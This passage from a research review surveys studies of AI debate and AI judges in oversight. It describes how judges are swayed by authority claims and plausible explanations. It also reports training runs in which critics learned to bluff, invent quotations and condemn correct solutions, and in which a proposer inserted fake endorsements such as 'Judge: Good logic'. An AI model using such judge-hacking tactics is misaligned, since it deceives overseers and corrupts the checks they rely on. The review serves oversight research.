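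A panel of AI models compared the transcripts and found that kind of error in 67–75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals: the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and counted how many extra faults it found in failed work. The effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely", and it was larger when the supposed source was more credible. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. This is good evidence that more certain wording, one form of rhetorical escalation, can sway a fairly recent AI judge even when it comes with no new facts.

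On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes were more effective at getting judges to fail good work than to pass bad work. In an oversight debate, that would favour a critic who makes unfounded criticisms. But a note had only about half the effect when it appeared partway through the record of the agent's work instead of in the judge's instructions. A debater's claims also reach the judge as part of the material under review, so a single false appeal to authority would probably do less damage in a debate than these notes did.

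Other researchers have found that AI judges rank sources by status. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and favoured those labelled as an AI's least. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar ranking across four levels of expertise, even on tasks with objective answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including authority bias, and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several. Overseers may not detect such biases by reading a judge's explanation. When a label marking an answer as recent changed a verdict in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the judge's written reasons rarely mentioned the label.

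AI judges can also resist persuasion. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), researchers tried to talk an AI referee for a role-playing game into allowing forbidden moves, such as opening a chest from too far away. They begged, joked and claimed that other games allowed it, but the referee usually refused. However, the referee had an explicit rule to apply, which an oversight judge often won't have.

### Calm explanations can mislead as much as persuasion

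A plausible explanation could still mislead a judge that resists all these appeals. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and an answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. Some prompts also supported the answer with a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning behind it, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

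| Text supporting the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. Every kind of supporting text also made them less likely to reject right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On average, the judges remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they accepted both more readily. Hwang and colleagues couldn't have detected this in their main experiment because they added persuasion only to wrong solutions.

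Generic text, or an explanation of a different question, didn't make judges more likely to accept the answer. The judges seem to have responded to specific reasons for the answer, even though the image contradicted those reasons.

Three AI models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was, and the ratings did not correlate with how badly each technique misled the judges. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points, while packing the argument with information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

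Removing heated language from a debate might not remove the judge's error. Threats reduced rejections by 15.2 points and plain justifications reduced them by 12.7, so a filter that turned every threat into a plain justification would have undone only 2.5 points of the effect. In the earlier counting problem, the proposer could calmly write that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, that these are separate lists, and that the total is therefore 53. A filter for tone would pass this, and a careless judge might accept it. A critic who points out that 15 is in both lists would help.

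The judges had no such critic, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. The effect also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of images.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the content of legal arguments from their form. They used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, and AI judges in 20 configurations chose between pairs of these arguments. Each advocate argued both sides across the trials, so each would win about half the time if only the merits mattered. The more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate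 faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time.

The advocates wrote half of their arguments from the facts alone and half from the facts plus a summary of the arguments in the real case. If some advocates win because they find better legal points, giving everyone the same points should narrow the gap between them. But among the ten judge configurations that used large models, the more successful advocate's average share of wins fell only from 64.0% to 63.2%.

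This suggests that presentation accounts for much of the advantage, but the test has limitations. Presentation includes clear logical structure as well as rhetoric, and the advocates may have found most of the legal points without help. The measure also exaggerates the gap. With about 100 trials per pair, the advocate with more wins would average 54% of them even if the judge tossed a coin. The cases have no agreed right answer, so a judge that followed the better advocate wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

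### The missing experiment on hostility

No published experiment appears to add goading or hostility to a judged debate with known answers. The threats in Cai and colleagues' experiment are the closest to hostility in this research, but they were arguments for an answer, with no opponent to provoke. The toxicity simulations had insults but no judge, and the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues tested a manipulative style more broadly.

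It is therefore unknown whether an AI judge would reward an insult, ignore it or hold it against the debater. GPT-4o gave lower scores to solutions that claimed majority support, which shows that a judge can penalise an irrelevant appeal, but it may respond differently to an insult.

To test whether insults make a judge less accurate, an experiment would need valid and spurious critiques, each in a calm and an insulting version. If insults made the judge reject more answers after both kinds of critique, without making it worse at telling valid critiques from spurious ones, the overseer could compensate by requiring a stronger case for rejection. But if insults made spurious critiques as convincing as valid ones, no threshold for rejection would separate the two.

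### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic gives a weak judge something better to rely on. A proposer wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the judges in the experiments with hidden stories, this judge could see the whole problem and the answer. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

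They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts in which its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate | Checking in debate without rebuttals |
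|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, judged by gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

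Debate helped in the first three pairings. The first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but remained statistically significant. The results for the last two pairings are consistent with no effect. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong answers. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in either of the unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The rule is based on only five pairings, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

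One programming problem required a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, and the proposer's program accepted some impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and passed the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for a tree with n nodes is 2n − 1. No three-node tree can therefore have a total below 5, yet the program would accept a total of 3. The judge checked this case step by step and rejected the program.

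In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table falsely stating that the program handled 0 separately, and confidently dismissed the objection.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, contrasts checking a criticism with taking it as "authority-based testimony". A judge that takes the critic's word is deferring to authority, even if the critic never mentions an expert. It hasn't asked what evidence the claim rests on, which is one of Walton's critical questions for expert opinion. Such deference had little effect on accuracy in the two unsuccessful pairings, presumably because the critic was about as accurate as the judge and was free to agree with a good answer. But a critic that had learned to win by any means could exploit a judge that had stopped checking its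 criticisms.

The stronger judges in this experiment nearly always checked, which seems more encouraging than the results of Brown and colleagues, whose Claude judges checked and then deferred anyway. The difference may be that a critic's counterexample gives the judge something specific to test, while an expert's bare verdict does not.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. This suggests that stopping after one critique could be a simple defence against turn-by-turn escalation. The critic could still be abusive in that critique, and the proposer couldn't answer a spurious one. The lack of a reply did no harm here because the critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers. Rebuttals could be worth keeping if critics are rewarded for every rejection,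 since they might then invent more faults.

Debate helped the stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5 35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger model did much better in consultancy. The weakest judges, which most need a critic's help, were also the least likely to check the critic's claims.

### Speaking second and arguing against one's beliefs

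The order of turns can also give a debater an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one format, the second debater could read the first debater's argument before replying in each round. The judge favoured the second debater, and the advantage was statistically significant in all but one pairing.

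Speaking first helped in the toxicity simulations, but those debates ended when one agent gave in, so the last word mattered less. When a judge decides the debate, the second debater can use the final turn to make a false claim or an accusation that the opponent has no chance to answer. Khan and colleagues avoided this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time. The judge still has to read one of them first, and Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended partly on whether the correct debater came first. An overseer can show the judge both orders and average the verdicts, but only if the debaters wrote simultaneously, because a reply doesn't make sense before the argument it answers.

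Carro and colleagues found that the models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 rated the arguments individually, without being told what each model believed, it scored those against the models' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

They take the win rates as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the models mostly agreed about these questions, so sincere debaters won because they argued for what the judge already believed. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. The questions have no known answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincerity made the judge more accurate.

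The insincere arguments also challenged the opponent's case slightly more, which isn't the same as insulting the opponent. The difference was too small for an overseer to identify the insincere debater from it.

### Instructions to the judge as a defence

The cheapest defence is to warn the judge, and several of these studies tried it.

| Judge | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (Hwang and colleagues) | Ignore attempts at persuasion | Weakened some appeals, such as consistency, but not identity or reciprocity |
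| Qwen 2.5 14B (Hwang and colleagues) | Reason step by step | Tended to strengthen the persuasion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Brown and colleagues) | Don't defer to earlier reviews | Share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Brown and colleagues) | Cite evidence for each requirement | Share fell from 18% to 16% |
| Ten multimodal judges (Cai and colleagues) | Decide conservatively | Rejection of wrong answers rose by a quarter in relative terms, with large differences between judges |
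| Qwen3.5 35B (Elasky and colleagues) | Distrust the proposer's defence and test an example | Macro-F1 was 8 points lower in consultancy and about the same in debate |

The warning to Sonnet 4.6 worked best, but it also made the judge less likely to correct its own mistakes. When the judge's first verdict was wrong, the expert note was right, and it led the judge to correct itself 30% of the time without the warning and 12% of the time with it.

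That is a good trade only for judges that are right more than about 58% of the time to begin with. At these rates, if every note contradicts the judge's first verdict, a judge that starts with 80 right verdicts out of 100 ends up with about 72 without the warning and 78 with it. A judge that starts with 50 ends up with 56 without the warning and between 53 and 54 with it. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably do less against an appeal they hadn't anticipated.

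Telling the judge to be skeptical can also lead it to reject correct answers. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases in which the Qwen judge rejected a correct answer that both debaters supported. The judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes by getting the arithmetic wrong. Yet removing the same skeptical instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it then wrote more of its verdicts in an unreadable format. Developers would need to test any warning on the judge they plan to use.

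Changing what the judge reads may be more promising. In the experiment with expert notes, asking Sonnet 4.6 to check for a fault swayed it far less than asserting that the fault was there. A separate model could therefore rewrite each debater's turn as a list of claims to check, leaving out who endorses them and how certain the debater is. "Three professors agree that 53 is beyond dispute" would become "Check whether the total is 53", and "Only a fool would miss that 15 is in both lists" would become "Check whether 15 is in both lists". None of these studies tried this. The rewriting model would have to be trustworthy, and a calm but false explanation would still reach the judge, so an opposing debater would still need to rebut it.

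## Training experiments in which debaters learned to escalate

In the experiments described so far, the debaters' instructions and earlier training determined how they argued, and winning one debate didn't change how they argued in the next. When developers train debaters using verdicts as rewards, the debaters can learn to use forceful language because it wins, even if nobody tells them to. Two teams found this in their training runs in 2026.

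### How a verdict comes to reward forceful language

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response receives a reward, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic by having the model write several critiques of the same solution, so differences in reward could come only from the critiques and from chance variation in the judge's votes.

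If the solution is wrong, a critique that points to the error will probably win more votes than a vague one, so training teaches the model to find errors. But a correct solution has no error to find, and under a zero-sum reward the critic gains nothing by conceding. A critique that wins an extra vote or two by claiming a catastrophic flaw then gets a higher reward than the others in its group, so even without any instruction to exaggerate, training makes such claims more likely.

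Debaters can also reuse a forceful phrase like "irrefutable flaw" against any solution, whereas a counterexample applies to only one. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that tricks of this kind carry over to new problems. Models trained with rewards from an AI judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on the ones they had trained on. The gap was much larger when the rewards came from the true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skill is more specific.

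Instructions did little to prevent escalation. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. They told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. They also told the judge to "Ignore persuasive language." After training, both kinds of critic attacked and nitpicked in the same way.

Training debaters to win can make the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, while training a consultant brought no such gain. In one transcript, two copies of the trained model each began their second speech by accusing the other of "a misinterpretation". An accusation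 that both sides make doesn't help the judge choose between them, but this judge could also read verified quotations from the story.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so they couldn't test whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. The two teams in 2026 were able to test this because their proposers chose their own answers.

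One team trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic, using problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public set of competition questions. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, as the judge, and some used the original Qwen model as a stronger judge. In the short format, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. In the long format, the proposer then replied and the critic wrote a closing statement.

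With the Llama judge, both formats improved the proposer's accuracy more than training on verdicts without a critic, though less than training on the true answers. But after about 50 steps of training in the long format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The transcripts showed why the weak judge had started rejecting more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof". This complaint is hard for a weak judge to dismiss, since almost any written solution leaves out some steps. In the long format, the critic also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution "appears correct" and then declare it "INCORRECT" in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also started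 rejecting more correct solutions, but more gradually.

The late attack breaks the rules of dialogue because the critic had accepted the solution and then withdrew its acceptance without a good reason. A program that recorded each side's commitments could easily flag the reversal without knowing any mathematics.

The accuracy figures are tentative because the team ran each condition only once and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The finding about the critic's behaviour is better supported, because Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with different models.

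### Why the proposer still improved

The proposer got better at mathematics while the judge got worse at recognising correct solutions. This is possible because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions, and that difference can remain even when the judge's accuracy falls a lot. The table gives an example with made-up numbers, in which 80% of solutions are correct.

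| | Before the critic learns to bluff | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 2% |
| Judge's accuracy | 86% | 36% |
| Average reward for a correct solution minus that for a wrong one | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The judge is now wrong most of the time, but it is still ten times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so the proposer earns more by being right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the same point that the judge's signal only needs to be informative on average. Learning would stop if the judge rejected everything, and training would favor wrong solutions if the critic's bluffs worked better against correct solutions than its real objections did against wrong ones.

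Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they instructed a critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as it did with an ordinary critic.

So a judge that has been hacked can still be useful for training a proposer, though it would be useless for checking a single answer. In the example, a developer who screened answers with the trained critic and the judge would reject four correct solutions out of five.

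### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which they trained a debater model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it.

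| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge's verdict, after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts alone and training on true answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters less than what happened after the peak. Developers need an AI judge most on tasks where nobody has the true answers. They can't see when accuracy has peaked on those tasks, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

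The judge's Matthews coefficient, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

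The proposer escalated more when it had no opponent. It used authoritative language, declared some problems flawed, and wrote comments as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

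In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order, one at a time, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer answered 128. Its solution included the remarks "Judge: Good logic" and "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, wasn't there. The judge accepted the solution. The proposer had assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning or might type some of the others before it arrives.

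In those remarks, the proposer appealed to authority by inventing endorsements. The remarks also show that escalation can begin without provocation, since nobody had attacked the solution.

With a critic present, the proposer no longer showed these behaviours late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. In one transcript, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the solution.

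In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues describe cruder tactics. Critics used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The critics had clearly learned to escalate, though the judge usually coped.

### Does it matter how the critic behaves?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's conduct mostly doesn't matter, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and the critic's job is to make that answer as good as possible. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie.

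Whether or not lying lawyers are a good analogy, the comparison has a weakness because the proposer and the critic are the same model with different instructions. Training the critic to bluff therefore also changes the proposer. Kenton and colleagues worry that an AI agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could learn more generally that the end justifies the means. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic might bluff elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work. Giving the critic separate weights would reduce the risk but double the memory needed for weights.

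They also concede that their critics fell short of the ideal lawyer. Writing in capital letters doesn't help a judge find a flaw, and a critic that focuses on this may be missing real errors.

### Limiting the critic's words

The judge's stability depended on a limit on the length of the critiques. In early runs without this limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long critiques regardless of their content.

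Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over. The limits didn't apply to the proposer's solution or to reasoning that the judge and the opposing debater couldn't see. All three limits kept the judge stable enough for the proposer to learn.

A word limit probably helps because rhetoric then takes up space that debaters could use for evidence, and because a short critique gives the judge fewer claims to check. But it doesn't remove the incentive to escalate. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

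Some real errors take too long to explain under a word limit. In the counting problem, a critic needs about 20 words to show that six numbers are in both lists. But an error in a long proof might depend on definitions and several earlier steps, and a critic with 100 words could only assert that it exists. The judge would then have to take the critic's word for it, which is the habit that lets debaters win by bluffing.

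Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models and formats leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the debaters. Their result is therefore encouraging for debate with short critiques, but it is less clear what would happen on tasks where a useful critique has to be long.

### Why a rebuttal helped a weak judge

To see how much the result depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on what the debaters told it.

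The critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. When the proposer was allowed a rebuttal, it also used capitals and made accusations against the critic.

The rebuttal still helped. The judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with both a critique and a rebuttal, less accurate with only a critique, and least accurate without a critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, a proposer trained with the weak judge was almost as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

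The most likely explanation is that the rebuttal gave the judge information as well as insults. An invented quotation is easy to expose because the proposer can point to what it wrote. If the critic in the counting problem falsely claims that the proposer listed 16 as a multiple of 5, the proposer can deny it, and a judge that can't redo the count can still check the list for 16. The insults may also have partly cancelled out, as they do in the simple model of escalation when both sides are equally good at it.

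The improvement was in the judge, which went back to discussing mathematical details. The critic didn't become more honest, since its first turn was much the same with and without a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative success and say that neither side behaved as they had hoped in the later turns.

The rebuttal made no difference for the standard judge, which could reason privately. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing, using debaters that had not been trained to win. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including mainly when the judge can't check a critique by itself and the critic has learned to bluff.

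### Why the two experiments came out differently

One team saw its judge deteriorate during debate training, while the other reported that debate protected the judge. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Qwen debaters | Gemini debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH | Questions like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the original Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
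| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last word | The critic | The critic, or the proposer if there is a rebuttal |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed stable for much longer than without a critic |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then held steady |

Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems. The Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training began, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems give a critic more incentive to be dishonest. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, a critic that makes only valid objections can win at most 5% of debates, so nearly all the extra reward it could earn comes from attacking correct solutions. That limit rises to 30% if the proposer is right 70% of the time. Limiting the model's reasoning made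 the proposer less accurate, but it also left the critic less room to find the errors.

Critique length and judge strength probably mattered at least as much. Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated when they removed the word limit and bluffed when they weakened the judge. The Qwen critic had a weak judge and several times as many words. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, they don't show how much each difference contributed.

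The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, critics learned to escalate without being told to, and debate produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic when the judge was weak. Neither experiment shows how much the escalation contributed to the critics' success, since a false claim might have won as many votes in calm language. Researchers could test this by rewriting the trained critics' turns in neutral words and showing the judge both versions.

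### Penalties and closing statements

The team that trained the Qwen debaters blamed the debate format for the critic's behaviour. The critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, not for being honest, and it always spoke last. The team suggested either having the debaters give their closing statements simultaneously or heavily penalising any critique that the proposer can show to be spurious. It hadn't yet tested either change and warned that fixing one failure might only expose another.

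The penalty for bluffing has to be large because bluffs are hard to catch. Suppose an undetected bluff gains the critic 0.25, and the proposer exposes one bluff in ten. The penalty must then exceed 2.25 (0.9 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1) for bluffing to lower the critic's average reward, which is more than the critic could earn by winning two debates. If the system also wrongly penalises 5% of honest critiques, the critic loses an average of about 0.11 per honest critique. It may then stop reporting errors when its confidence is low.

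Someone also has to decide which critiques are spurious. The proposer has an incentive to call them all spurious, and a judge that falls for bluffs can't reliably recognise them. On problems with known answers, developers could automatically penalise the critic for attacking a correct solution and hope that it stays honest on other problems.

In a related test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A reward for honest persuasion may therefore be a weak incentive if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments. In preliminary runs, they also allowed debates to end in a draw, but this worked no better than having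 no critic.

If both debaters wrote their closing statements simultaneously, the critic would no longer have the last word. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters already wrote all their speeches this way. But a critic could still save its attack for its closing statement, leaving the proposer to guess what it would be. A rule against new objections in closing statements would prevent this. Giving the proposer the final turn would let it answer the attack, but the proposer could then make the last unanswered accusation.

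### Selecting persuasive arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for training that also works on models whose weights researchers can't change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6 35B, judged every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side wrote n drafts and used the one that did best with the judge. Raising n imitates stronger training, and the researchers could raise it for each side separately.

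If the judge ranks N solutions from worst to best, the best of n random drafts is the solution in position r with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being the best draft when n = 10, compared with 2% when n = 1.

Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs but raised it by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic countered the losses. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. On average, using the critic's most effective critique instead of a random one made almost no difference.

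This last result seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which a critic that didn't train along with the proposer was no better than having no critic. The results may differ because the proposers exploited the judge to different degrees. Selecting from 50 drafts can only find tricks that the original model already uses, and a standard critic may be enough to counter those. A model in training can develop new tricks, such as impersonating the judge in nearly every solution, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter them. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method treats each problem separately and so can't detect tricks that work on every problem. This makes the method poorly suited to detecting escalation, which helps a debater on almost any problem.

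Another problem with rewarding verdicts is that a critic can be rewarded for a miscalculation that supports the right verdict, as one of the group's examples shows. A program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two points attached, its formula gave 6. The critic wrote that the right answer was 4 and that this "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, so training would have rewarded the critic, but the right answer is 5. The first step from the centre reaches one of the two points. Each later trip back through the centre takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other point, which adds four steps on average.

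### Convincing errors without heated language

A model can also learn to fool its judge without escalating its rhetoric. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without a critic, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning to leave plenty of room for error. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

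The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. They also fooled models not involved in the training. After training, judges from three different companies unanimously accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. A panel of judges is therefore a limited defence, even when they come from different developers.

Telling the judge to recalculate the answer still left it accepting 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown reduced that to 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing somebody else's answer had distracted it from solving them.

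An oversight judge could likewise write down its own answer before reading the debate, so that rhetoric would have no effect on that answer. But this only works if the judge can solve the problem. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment failed on a third of its problems, and if it had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected many correct solutions. Zhou found that committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse on programming problems. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, and this defence works least well on those.

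Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a judge's vulnerability depends on the judge itself or on how it compares with the model being trained. The October 2026 experiment paired two small Qwen models with eight judges in 12 combinations, again without a critic. Average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any combination, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

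Wang scored how deeply each judge was fooled, from 0 if it accepted no more wrong answers than before training to 1 if it accepted them all. Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training tended to be less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). Size alone was a poor predictor, since scores among judges with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 0.37 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for an OLMo model.

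The evidence about how quickly judges are fooled is weaker. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over the model in training was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the judge's own ability from its lead over the model. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the study provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger debater. A developer choosing a judge would do better to test how well it tells right answers from wrong ones on the task at hand than to rely on its size.

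### What maths problems can't show about contested questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with a checkable answer, most of them in mathematics. Checkable answers let researchers measure judge hacking, but they also made escalation easier to resist, because a judge in doubt about a solution can redo a calculation. Judges have no such check when deciding whether a policy is fair or a research plan is promising. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to distinguish from sound ones on such questions.

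Escalation is also harder to define. In the counting problem, an accusation of bad faith is irrelevant because anyone can check whether 15 is in both lists. In a debate about whether to trust a company's safety claims, the company's motives are part of the evidence. Penalizing every accusation during training would discourage some legitimate arguments, while penalizing only irrelevant ones would require a judge that can identify them. People also have stronger prior opinions about such questions than about geometric sequences, and debaters can exploit those opinions.

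Developers may not notice when debaters are fooling the judge. Without known correct answers, they can't calculate the judge's accuracy or Matthews coefficient, and the reward still looks good. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This may not be reliable, because Zhou found that answers from a model that had learned to fool one judge also fooled larger judges and judges from other companies. If the stronger judge has some of the same weaknesses, both judges could rate the debates as improving when the debaters are only becoming more persuasive.
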